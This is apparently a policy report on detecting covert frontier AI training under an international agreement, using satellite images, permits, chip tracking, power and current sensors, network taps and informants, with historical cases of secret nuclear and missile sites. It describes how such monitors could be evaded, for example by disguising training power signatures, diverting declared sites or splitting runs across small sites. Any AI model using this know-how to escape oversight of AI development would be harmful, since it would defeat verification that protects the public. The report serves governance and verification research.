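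**Equipment orders.** Builders usually order turbines and large transformers before any digging starts. Foreign manufacturers would have a record of the buyer, although a state can order through an ordinary utility or buy secondhand machines. Moving a project's orders ahead of others could also attract attention, because other customers would see their deliveries slip and some would probably ask why. IFP (2025), an American think tank, suggested that the US government use the Defense Production Act to give data centers this kind of priority for turbines and transformers.

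An air permit lists the type and number of machines and the fuel they use, which is more than a satellite image can show before the machines arrive. But democracies can suppress these documents too. IFP lists exemptions in American law that let agencies keep classified information out of environmental reviews and waive endangered-species protections for national security reasons. IFP wanted agencies to use these exemptions to build faster, but they would work equally well for concealment.

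**Tenders.** Chinese public bodies publish a lot about what they buy. C4ADS (2026), a research organization in Washington, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Their purchasing records named the chips, which intermediaries had bundled into much larger contracts. It also found 50 export shipments worth $13.4 million going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These numbers are tiny next to 660,000, and they come from buyers who made little effort to hide. A state trying to conceal a cluster would not publish the tender.

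**Completion filings.** The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. The first building was running 20 months later. In September 2026 the local government announced the completion filing for another building, and Epoch AI expects it to start running in December, after three months of server installation. Press reports gave the share of racks in use and the number of chips planned for a later building. Local officials had good reason to publicize this project, but officials involved in a covert one would be under orders to keep quiet.

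These records are more useful together than separately. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes linking them the way banks link transactions to catch money laundering, so that a new shell company, a server import and a power upgrade at the same address would stand out. The paper calls the idea very raw, and its list of data sources came from GPT. Most of the government registers on that list are American or European, so it includes almost none for the country that is hardest to cover.

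### How long quiet projects stay quiet in America

American developers often keep their projects quiet by asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements and by using shell companies. If such projects regularly went unnoticed until they were finished, paper records would be of little use even in an open society.

This secrecy generally seems to hide the customer's name better than the building. Cleanview found its 500 planned data centers despite the shell companies. An official who has signed a non-disclosure agreement still has to process rezonings and permits, which often require a public notice. For these projects, outsiders had some warning well before any chips could start running. But a list of discovered projects doesn't show how many went undiscovered, and nobody appears to have measured how many months a non-disclosure agreement usually delays discovery.

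The customer can remain unknown for much longer. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that it may not know who uses a data center even after a perfect analysis. AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies, and the permits name only the cloud company or its subsidiary. An inspectorate would face the same problem if a covert training run took place in a building officially owned by an ordinary cloud provider.

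In Memphis, xAI was running turbines before the permit paperwork was complete. This case is worrying because permits give no warning when a builder is willing to ignore the permit process.

### People who talk

A large building project involves many people who could reveal it. Laborers may know only that they are pouring concrete, but the engineers who design the cooling and power systems have to know what the building is for. They know this before construction begins, when satellites have nothing to photograph.

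*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects. It suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research, and use informants and intercepted communications to learn what they are working on. The paper also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as a covert project to see which researchers would join it, or which chip owners would rent or sell to it. Stings could catch a project while it is still recruiting, though they suit a government policing its own citizens better than one investigating a rival state.

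Human sources take a long time to cultivate, and inspectors can't plan when one will come forward. A state running a covert program would also choose staff it trusts, keep them on a closed site and punish anyone who spoke. But it can't withhold a defector as easily as it can withhold a grid application. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI makes human sources more important because it spreads disinformation and noise, even as technical surveillance becomes cheap. Forged permits and shipping documents would add to that noise, so an inspectorate may increasingly need a person to confirm what is in the records.

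### Which trace comes first

In a commercial project the grid application or equipment order comes first, then permits and ground clearing, and the chips arrive last. A covert project that depends on foreign chips would probably start with the chips, because collecting them outside the registry takes time. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2025, or about 40,000 a month for all buyers. A project that obtained a tenth of that flow would need 20 months, longer than the 18-month build, to gather the 79,000 chips for a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP.

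A registry might therefore reveal that chips are missing before anyone clears the ground for a data center. If inspectors count the chips at each facility once a year, a theft goes unnoticed for six months on average, and chips diverted before installation could go unnoticed for longer. China could get chips much faster from its own factories. At the 2026 rate, Huawei produces 79,000 H100-equivalents in about five weeks, and without inspectors in the factories, there would be no foreign record of their disappearance.

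Chip tracking can narrow the search for covert sites but can't replace it, because it doesn't show where a missing chip is. If inspectors can't account for 50,000 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster those chips could form would draw about 75 megawatts. Analysts can then look for new power supplies of up to that size in the countries where the chips were last seen, though a cheat could split the chips among smaller sites. If every chip is accounted for, an unexplained half-built hall is much more likely to be a warehouse or an ordinary data center, and inspectors can use their visits on better leads. The search for buildings matters most where chip counts are least reliable, which at present means for chips made in China and chips that disappeared from the records before an agreement began.

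## What if no new data center is needed?

Watching construction gives no warning if a state can carry out a covert training run in buildings it already has. It could divert a declared data center from lawful work. It could use chips and buildings that it acquired before the agreement and never declared. Or it could wait until better algorithms and chips make the cluster it needs small enough to fit in an ordinary building.

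If a state diverts an existing data center to covert training, construction gives other states no warning. If it uses an older site that it never declared, the construction is already over, and other states can find evidence of it only in whatever archives have kept. If the computing power needed for training keeps falling, construction still gives some warning for now, but less each year.

### Diverting a declared data center

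The largest declared sites could finish a forbidden run quickly. Epoch AI lists five American data centers with more than 600,000 H100-equivalents each. At 40% of peak speed, the largest of them, Colossus 2, would complete 10^27 FLOP in 26 days and 10^26 FLOP in less than three. Other states would know the site's location and computing power, but not when its owner started to cheat. They would have to detect the run while it was under way, using equipment in or around the data center.

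In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that accounted for each one. The inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the declared training to check that the records were genuine. A small sample is enough because a large run occupies many chips. If a forbidden run uses 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those it uses.

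Shavit's scheme relies on the chips to keep accurate records, but the state that owns the chips might tamper with them. More recent proposals put the monitoring equipment outside the chips.

**Power meters.** During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging updates, which draws less power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a meter on a data center's power supply to detect this rhythm. If the owner didn't try to hide training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of runs. The best disguise they found, which varies the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. A full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of the disguised runs, and in small-scale tests the disguise required 93 to 267% more computation to get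 the same result.

A one-day delay would be acceptable for a run that takes 26 days. It would be too long under a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP, because Colossus 2 could complete one in about six hours. In the simulation, a single job was assumed to use 90% of the computing power, and a few small training jobs in the remaining 10% counted as normal background activity. A cheat who used only 5% of Colossus 2 might be mistaken for that background activity and still complete 10^26 FLOP in 52 days.

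Sensors on individual chips detect training faster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program then flagged any current that looked different from this recording. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

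At that rate, a million sensors would raise more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would trigger thousands of sensors at once. A more serious problem is that the owner might secretly train a model while inspectors record the permitted work. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm level made the program miss one kind of disguised run completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

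A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a data center and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the data, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the data later. The inspectors get the hashes, and the owner keeps the data until the inspectors ask to check some of it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that such taps would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. Tapping the much busier cables between the chips would probably require a gradual rollout.

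The taps' recordings make it possible to check declared work by re-running it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which inspectors choose a random sample of the recorded work, each side repeats it on computers it trusts, and the two sides compare results. Baker and colleagues also have inspectors check that the declared work adds up to all the computing the site could have done, because a secret run would leave some of that computing unaccounted for.

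### How ready the monitoring tools are

Re-running works best for finished models, since repeating the same request under the same conditions can give exactly the same output. Training is harder to repeat, because each step depends on all the steps before it. Cankaya would start with finished models. Until inspectors can verify the training itself, Cankaya would rely on testing models after training, though inspectors can test only the models an owner admits to having.

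Taps also miss any link that the inspectors don't know about, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues leave the search for secret communication devices to others. Baker and colleagues list the taps, sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures as equipment that someone still has to design or identify. Cryptography might eventually let an owner prove that a training run followed the rules without revealing the model. Peigné (2026) proposes a method in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but acknowledges that researchers who recently analyzed such proofs consider them impractical for the largest models. For now, rules based on training compute depend on developers' own reports.

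Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that monitoring tools must get beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by states. Switching the chips off remains the fallback, but that would also end all their lawful uses.

If monitoring inside data centers works, inspectors can stop a large run within days or even seconds, which is much better than any warning from outside. If the monitoring fails, the parties may have no warning before the run is complete.

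### Chips and buildings from before the agreement

Barnett warns that governments expecting an agreement might stockpile chips in advance to keep some computing power unmonitored, and might refuse to let the agreement cover chips in sensitive military data centers.

Construction at such sites is already over, but other states can recover part of what they missed from archived images. Epoch AI launched its database of data centers in 2025, but its history of *Google Omaha*, in Nebraska, begins with land clearing in November 2021, and its history of *Google New Albany*, in Ohio, goes back to March 2021. Epoch AI also estimated that the first building at *Google Omaha* started running in April 2024, based on how long the roof and surrounding equipment had looked complete.

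Both sites belong to a well-known company, and Epoch AI could also use a draft air permit that described the cooling towers at Omaha. An undeclared site would be much harder to reconstruct, because analysts would first have to find it. The archive might also have no pictures from the months when the cooling equipment or the rows for the racks were visible.

Sales records can narrow the search, because they show when the chips left the factory. If a batch disappeared in 2025, analysts can look only at buildings that have gained cooling equipment, generators or power lines since then. Analysts outside China may have no sales records for chips made there.

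Inspectors can also look for places with enough electricity. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use so much power that a 30-megawatt cluster would account for no more than a fifth of their consumption. The sites are refineries, steel mills, chemical complexes and similar plants. Inspectors could visit all of them if the state let them in.

Stockpiled chips wear out, but perhaps not fast enough to matter. Parshall expects every 16 chips to need about one repair visit a year, so a cluster of 50,000 would need some 3,000 visits a year. If chip tracking worked, the spare parts would have to come from the same stockpile. The cluster would lose value more slowly than it does today, because an agreement that holds back chips and research also keeps old hardware competitive for longer.

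States can reduce this problem by starting to monitor construction before they sign an agreement. The images and permits they collect during negotiations would show what each side was building at the time. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, and that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centers are.

### How fast the necessary cluster shrinks

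According to Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, each of the five buildings has 79 megawatts for computing equipment, but the later ones hold far more computing power because their chips are better.

| Building | Starts running | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 |
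| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 |

Epoch AI expects the site's computing capacity to grow 4.5-fold between now and the third quarter of 2028, and its power only 1.7-fold. The fifth building should have ten times the capacity of the first, an increase of about 70% a year. The last two rows are forecasts, and both plots were still bare ground in May 2026.

The same progress lets an owner upgrade an old building. If Google put 2028 chips into the first building, the building could have ten times the computing capacity with the same electricity. The new chips might need different cooling, but satellite images would show no new land clearing, foundations or roof.

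Newer chips save floor space too. According to Parshall, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s, so a B200 cluster needs fewer than half as many servers as an H100 cluster with the same computing capacity. It also uses about 40% less power.

Better algorithms and training data also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, but estimates of how fast this happens differ enormously:

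- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold reduction a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16- to 60-fold and expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

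The highest figures describe how quickly others can match a capability that someone has already reached. Part of that speed comes from training on a stronger model's outputs. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of the computation used to train the larger model. A cheat who wants to surpass every existing model has no stronger model to train on.

A cheat with a small cluster may also benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, one of these innovations reduced the necessary computation 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. But those runs were tiny, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds at the sizes an agreement would ban.

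### When a 48-megawatt site becomes a 10-megawatt site

Suppose a state wants to complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at a site of no more than 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which satellites start to miss data centers. At 40% of peak speed it needs about 32,000 H100s, which draw 48 megawatts at Teague and colleagues' 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If the power needed for the same result falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until a site of P megawatts can shrink to 10 is

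years = ln(P ÷ 10) ÷ ln(r)

The table applies this to the 48-megawatt site and to one ten times as large, which could complete 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The first three rows use Scher and Thiergart's estimate that computation per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. The last row uses slower rates, 1.5-fold a year for algorithms and 6% a year for chips, which Parshall takes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* for a world with a strict agreement. The 6% is assumed to apply to power as well as to price.

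| What improves | Yearly reduction in power (r) | From 48 MW to 10 MW | From 480 MW to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.6 | 3.3 years | 8.2 years |
| Chips, and algorithms 3-fold | 4.8 | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
| Chips, and algorithms 10-fold | 16 | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| Both, slowed by an agreement | 1.6 | 3.4 years | 8.3 years |

If an agreement bans a fixed number of FLOP, better algorithms don't help anyone reach that number, so the first row applies. But a ban is meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach those. With threefold algorithmic progress, the site needed shrinks from 48 megawatts to 10 in a year. A determined state would need about a year to build the larger site on empty ground, so it might do just as well to wait and build the smaller one.

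An agreement that restricted research and access to new chips would delay this point by more than two years for the smaller site and by almost six years for the larger one (last row).

### Splitting the run among small sites

A developer training an AI covertly may not have to wait for a new data center to be built if it can spread the training run over several existing sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. Ordinary internet connections can handle these exchanges, but every site needs enough memory to hold the entire model.

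Parshall calculates that 12 sites with 2,048 H100s each could complete 10^27 FLOP in two years, assuming they use 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed. Together they would need about a fifth more chips than a single large cluster. Each site would draw 3.3 megawatts, well below the level at which satellites reliably detect data centers. A state willing to wait two years could therefore complete the run without any building that would stand out during construction.

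Inspectors can respond by visiting possible hosts at random, because finding one site exposes the whole project. If n of N possible hosts contain chips, the number of visits needed to find at least one with 95% probability is about

visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites whose normal power use could hide 16 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 131 of them, so about 5,300 visits over two years should find at least one. By comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make around 30,000 visits a year. For the 12 larger sites, 77 visits a year would be enough if the cheater used only hosts of the expected size. A run of 10^25 FLOP is much harder to catch because it needs only 13 small sites, and finding one would take at least 24,000 visits a year.

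Electricity companies have already found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and reduced the theft by more than 80%. But the utility could trust its own measurements, while inspectors in a rival state would have to rely on the government they suspected for measurements and for permission to enter buildings.

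### What each reply covers

States can respond by gathering their chips into monitored sites. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centers, although chips will spread more widely unless governments intervene. Gathering them helps most against diversion, because inspectors can then reach every declared cluster. It also makes smaller clusters harder to fill if all new chips go to monitored sites. It doesn't help with chips that a state hid before signing.

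Lowering the compute threshold accounts for the falling compute needed to train a dangerous model, but it doesn't make small sites easier to find. Barnett expects the approach to fail if a single consumer chip can eventually train such a model. A lower threshold also makes it harder to catch an existing data center being diverted to covert training, because exceeding the limit takes less time; Colossus 2 could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 37 minutes.

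The best argument for still watching construction is that a state needs more computing power than it can easily hide if it wants to surpass the most capable existing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A small cluster with better algorithms may therefore reproduce last year's best model but fall short of this year's. This argument applies where better algorithms reduce the computing power that training requires, and where a state's hidden stock of chips is too small to compete.

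The argument that construction gives time to detect covert training doesn't apply to diversion, because the largest declared sites are already big enough. Colossus 2 could do ten times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest known run, in a little over four months. The argument also gets weaker under an agreement that works. If the parties stop training larger models, the level a cheater has to exceed stays fixed while the cluster needed to exceed it keeps shrinking.

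## How early were secret weapons sites found in the past?

Governments have searched for each other's secret construction projects for decades. In the four cases where the public record gives usable dates, outsiders identified the site before it started operating. The earliest identification came about a third of the way through construction, and the latest came with about 5% of the time left.

The last column of the table is calculated as

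share passed = time from start of construction to identification ÷ time from start of construction until the site was ready or due to be ready

"Identified" means the first public disclosure, except for Al Kibar. The American government revealed that site only after Israel destroyed it, so the table uses the date when American officials concluded it was a reactor.

| Site | Construction began | First suspicion | Identified | Outcome | Share passed |
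|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | First half of 1981 (estimate) | July 1983 | July 1983 | Work stopped in 1987 or 1988; violation admitted in October 1989 | About 35% |
| Natanz pilot enrichment plant, Iran | 2001 | Late 2001 | August 2002 | Declared in February 2003; first uranium in June 2003 | About 55% |
| Natanz main enrichment plant, Iran | 2001 | Late 2001 | August 2002 | Declared in February 2003; first centrifuges due in early 2005 | About 30% |
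| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 (Iran says late 2007) | Some years before 2009 | September 2009 | Inspected in October 2009; bombed in June 2025 | About 65% |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2003 | Spring 2007 | Bombed in September 2007 | About 95% |
| Missile silo fields, China | No firm date | No firm date | 2021 | Find confirmed by US Strategic Command | Cannot be calculated |

These shares are rough because some start dates are known only to the year, and the calculation uses the middle of that year. The true share could be from about 40 to 65% for the Natanz pilot plant and from about 50 to 75% for Fordow.

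### A radar facing the wrong way

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. It required each country to place early-warning radars at its edge, facing outward, which made them less useful for guiding a nationwide defense. In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The United States immediately called it a violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The news was public by July 27, the date of a newspaper column about the radar cited in Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating*.

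Construction of the Soviet radar at Abalakovo was already well advanced in the first image of its transmitter building. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a declassified American report, says that the frame was complete and that workers had installed components over about three-quarters of the antenna's height. The analysts had no pictures of the start of the work, so they compared the building with two similar Soviet radars whose construction they had followed. They concluded that this one had been under construction for two to two and a half years, and thought the exterior could be finished by 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* says the radar was expected to start operating in 1987.

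Krasnoyarsk is the strongest example in favor of watching construction, because the treaty's rule concerned things a satellite can see. The analysts concluded from the 20-degree tilt of the antennas that the radar was for early warning, not for guiding interceptors, but the treaty prohibited both kinds in that location. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that it contradicted the treaty.

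Even so, work continued for at least four years after the discovery. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* dates the halt to October 1987, while the same paper's *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates it to October 1988. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, when the United States was refusing to conclude a new strategic weapons treaty until the radar came down.

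### Two enrichment plants in Iran

Uranium enrichment uses fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be made into bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

Iran began building two enrichment plants at Natanz in 2001, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The pilot plant was to hold about 1,000 centrifuges and the main plant more than 50,000. (The Carnegie Endowment (2003) gives 2000 as the likely start, which would make the discovery look later.)

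An Iranian opposition group exposed the Natanz site in August 2002 but wrongly described it as a place for making nuclear fuel. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) argues that American intelligence had found it first. It quotes a trade journalist's report from December 2002 that American analysts had been growing more suspicious for about a year, partly because of satellite images and partly because of what Iran was buying. The United States had given the IAEA the site's coordinates about six months before that report. The article also points to an informant inside the smuggling network that supplied Iran's centrifuge designs.

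Timing mattered at Natanz because Iran was burying the plant. In December 2002 the State Department said that images showed what might be three large structures below ground level, some of which workers were already covering with earth. Anyone who first looked a year or two later would have seen much less.

When the IAEA's director visited in February 2003, the pilot plant already contained more than 100 centrifuges. It received its first uranium on June 25, ten months after the opposition group's public disclosure. The main plant, which posed the larger danger, received its first centrifuges about two and a half years after the disclosure, so the warning there was much longer.

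Fordow was harder to recognize. It lies in tunnels on a military base near the city of Qom. Satellite images showed work there from 2002 to 2004, and construction resumed in 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed* concludes that the earlier work was probably for an ordinary military tunnel. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) quotes an analyst at the institute as saying that Iran's armed forces have hundreds of such tunnels. The images therefore showed the site years before anyone outside government could distinguish it from other military tunnels.

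American, French and British intelligence agencies had known about Iran's Fordow enrichment site for several years before 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 65% figure therefore measures how late the public learned of the site, which was later than the agencies did. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* reports that Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on September 21, 2009, and that the three governments announced it four days later. Inspectors went in a month after that and found no centrifuges. Iran finished the plant despite the early exposure, and the United States bombed it on June 22, 2025, according to *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant*.

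### Al Kibar, where the building gave nothing away

The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how suspicion of the Syrian project grew over several years. In 2001 American agencies began receiving information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and Syrian officials. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear-related, but they did not know where any work was taking place. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in a region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched images of that region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

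The search took place in 2005 or 2006, when the outside of the building was already complete. Analysts then checked older images, but the only sharp ones showed the building in much the same state.

Syria had worked hard to disguise the reactor. After finishing the main hall, builders added thin walls and a false roof that hid its resemblance to a North Korean reactor. The site lay in a canyon behind an earth mound, and it had no power lines, large ventilation system or obvious cooling equipment. Pipes were to carry water from the river to an underground tank.

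In the spring of 2007, American officials obtained proof in the form of dozens of handheld photographs, taken inside and outside the reactor building over time. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images. The officials wouldn't say who took the photographs, but whoever did must have had access to the site. Israel bombed the reactor on September 6, before it had received any fuel. The Americans estimated it was weeks or possibly months from operating.

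The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. They still believed it was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. A half-built data center would raise the same difficulty, since identifying the building would not establish what it was for.

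### Inflatable domes in China

China had not announced its new missile silos, though no treaty forbade them. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how outside researchers found them without secret information. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen noticed a military exercise in a short clip from Chinese state television and worked out that it had taken place in a training area of 1,000 square kilometers, where China was building silos under inflatable domes. Within a month, researchers had found three more fields, with room for 320 silos, by looking for similar domes.

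The domes were meant to keep out desert weather and hide the work from satellites. But China used the same distinctive domes everywhere, which made the other fields easier to find. Korda does not say when construction began, so the case shows what private analysts can find but not how quickly.

Images played a part in all these discoveries, but usually someone first had a reason to look in a particular place. That reason was a television clip for the silos, intelligence about people for Al Kibar, and probably purchases and an informant for Natanz. Krasnoyarsk is the only case in which a satellite is known to have provided the first lead.

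### The false alarm at Kumchang-ri

Satellites also provided the first lead at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, but the lead was wrong. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that images from 1989 showed pipelines and tunnels under construction. The military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was working there, and workers had removed enough soil to make room for a reactor. Some analysts thought the nearby dams and pipeline would supply its cooling water.

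North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear program, and a new reactor would have broken that agreement. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed a site at Kumchangni was a secret nuclear complex, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998). FAS's *Kumchangni* records a South Korean politician's claim that the site would soon let the North produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

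A team of 14 Americans finally visited in May 1999 and spent two days measuring and filming the tunnels. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's findings that the tunnels were mostly bare rock and showed no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department also concluded that the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor.

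The false alarm had several costs:

- **Time.** Nine months passed between the newspaper report and the inspection, and the two governments needed four rounds of talks to arrange it.
- **Concessions.** North Korea initially demanded $300 million. The United States refused to pay for access, but it agreed to a project to improve potato growing. NTI reports that North Korea also received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. American officials insisted that food aid was humanitarian and had nothing to do with the visit.
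- **Political support.** The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* recounts how doubts about the site and North Korea's missiles nearly led Congress to cut off $35 million for fuel oil that the United States had promised under the 1994 agreement.

After the inspection, the State Department said the tunnels could still house a nuclear facility if they were substantially changed. A second team returned a year later and found them unchanged and empty, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Inspectors who visit an unfinished site can establish only what it contains that day, so an empty data-center hall that could later hold chips would also need repeated visits.

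States may also be allowed only a few inspections. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. These inspections would check whether underground tremors came from bombs or earthquakes. Under such a limit, a mistake like Kumchang-ri would use up a large part of the year's allowance.

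### How nuclear inspection came to cover construction

States once didn't have to tell nuclear inspectors about a new plant until it was nearly finished. Code 3.1 of the detailed arrangements between the IAEA and each state sets the deadline for reporting a new facility. The 1976 version required states to provide design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), this left inspectors too little time to prepare.

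In 1992 the IAEA's governing board asked states to accept a stricter reporting rule, the modified Code 3.1. A state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever comes first, and more details as the design develops, through construction and commissioning. Iran followed the old rule until February 26, 2003, days after the IAEA's director had visited Natanz, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

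Under the old rule, Iran did not have to report the pilot plant at Natanz until 180 days before it received uranium. The first uranium arrived in June 2003, which put the deadline in late December 2002. Counting from mid-2001, Iran could have kept the plant secret for the first three-quarters of construction without breaking the rule. The modified code would have required Iran to report the plant before construction began.

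The change also makes the inspectors' job simpler in principle. They don't have to prove that a state has made or intends to make weapons, only that it decided to build a nuclear facility and did not say so. After the American briefing on Al Kibar, the IAEA's director at the time, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that Syria had a duty to report even the planning of such a facility, as VOA reported. The reactor had never contained nuclear material. (For a similar duty covering data centers, see "What rules would let states act on an unfinished site?")

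### Iran's withdrawal from the rule

On March 29, 2007, Iran told the IAEA that it was going back to the 180-day version. The agency replied that neither side could change the arrangement alone. Iran stopped following the modified code anyway, and the two have disagreed about its status for much of the time since.

This is why so many people argued over when work on Fordow began. Iran planned to start operating the plant in 2011, so under the old rule it would not have had to report anything before July 2010. If it decided to build the plant after March 2007, by its own interpretation it declared the plant early. If it decided in 2006, it broke a rule that it still accepted at the time.

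Satellite images could not settle whether construction began before Iran withdrew from the modified code. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan) puts the start between January 2006 and June 2007, and Iran withdrew during that period. An image from June 17, 2007 already shows renewed work, which contradicts Iran's claim that construction started in the second half of that year. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, says documents from an Iranian archive prove the claim false. The IAEA considered the violation clear either way, because in its view the modified code still applied and even a decision in late 2007 required a report long before September 2009.

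But the IAEA's lawyers were cautious about how serious the violation was. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) says that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the detailed arrangements. But it adds that the agency had accepted the old version of those arrangements for some 22 years, so returning to it is hard to call a breach of the main safeguards agreement. The adviser was firmer on access, saying that Iran's refusal to let inspectors check a reactor under construction at Arak was inconsistent with the main agreement, which gives inspectors a continuing right to verify designs at any stage of construction.

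In 2021 Iran again stopped applying the modified code, which requires states to report construction plans. IRNA (2024), Iran's state news agency, described the code as one of several voluntary measures that Iran had ended after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement, but the IAEA's board called it a legal obligation in June 2024. Earlier that year Iran had broken ground on a new power reactor without the required notice, according to FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024). A duty to report construction plans is therefore weaker if it is in a side arrangement that a state can plausibly claim to have left.

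### Checking a building against its declared design

Once a state has declared a plant, inspectors compare the building with the design. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes how they did this at Fordow:

1. Iran filled in a questionnaire about the plant's design, and the inspectors asked for a more detailed version.
2. Inspectors spent two days examining every part of the plant. They photographed the pipes and equipment and took samples that could reveal traces of nuclear material.
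3. They calculated from the layout what the plant could do. It had room for 16 groups of centrifuges, about 3,000 machines in total.
4. They compared the result with Iran's answers and with design details that other governments had supplied, and found that all three matched.
5. They asked for the original drawings and for interviews with the designers, to check Iran's account of when and why it had built the plant.

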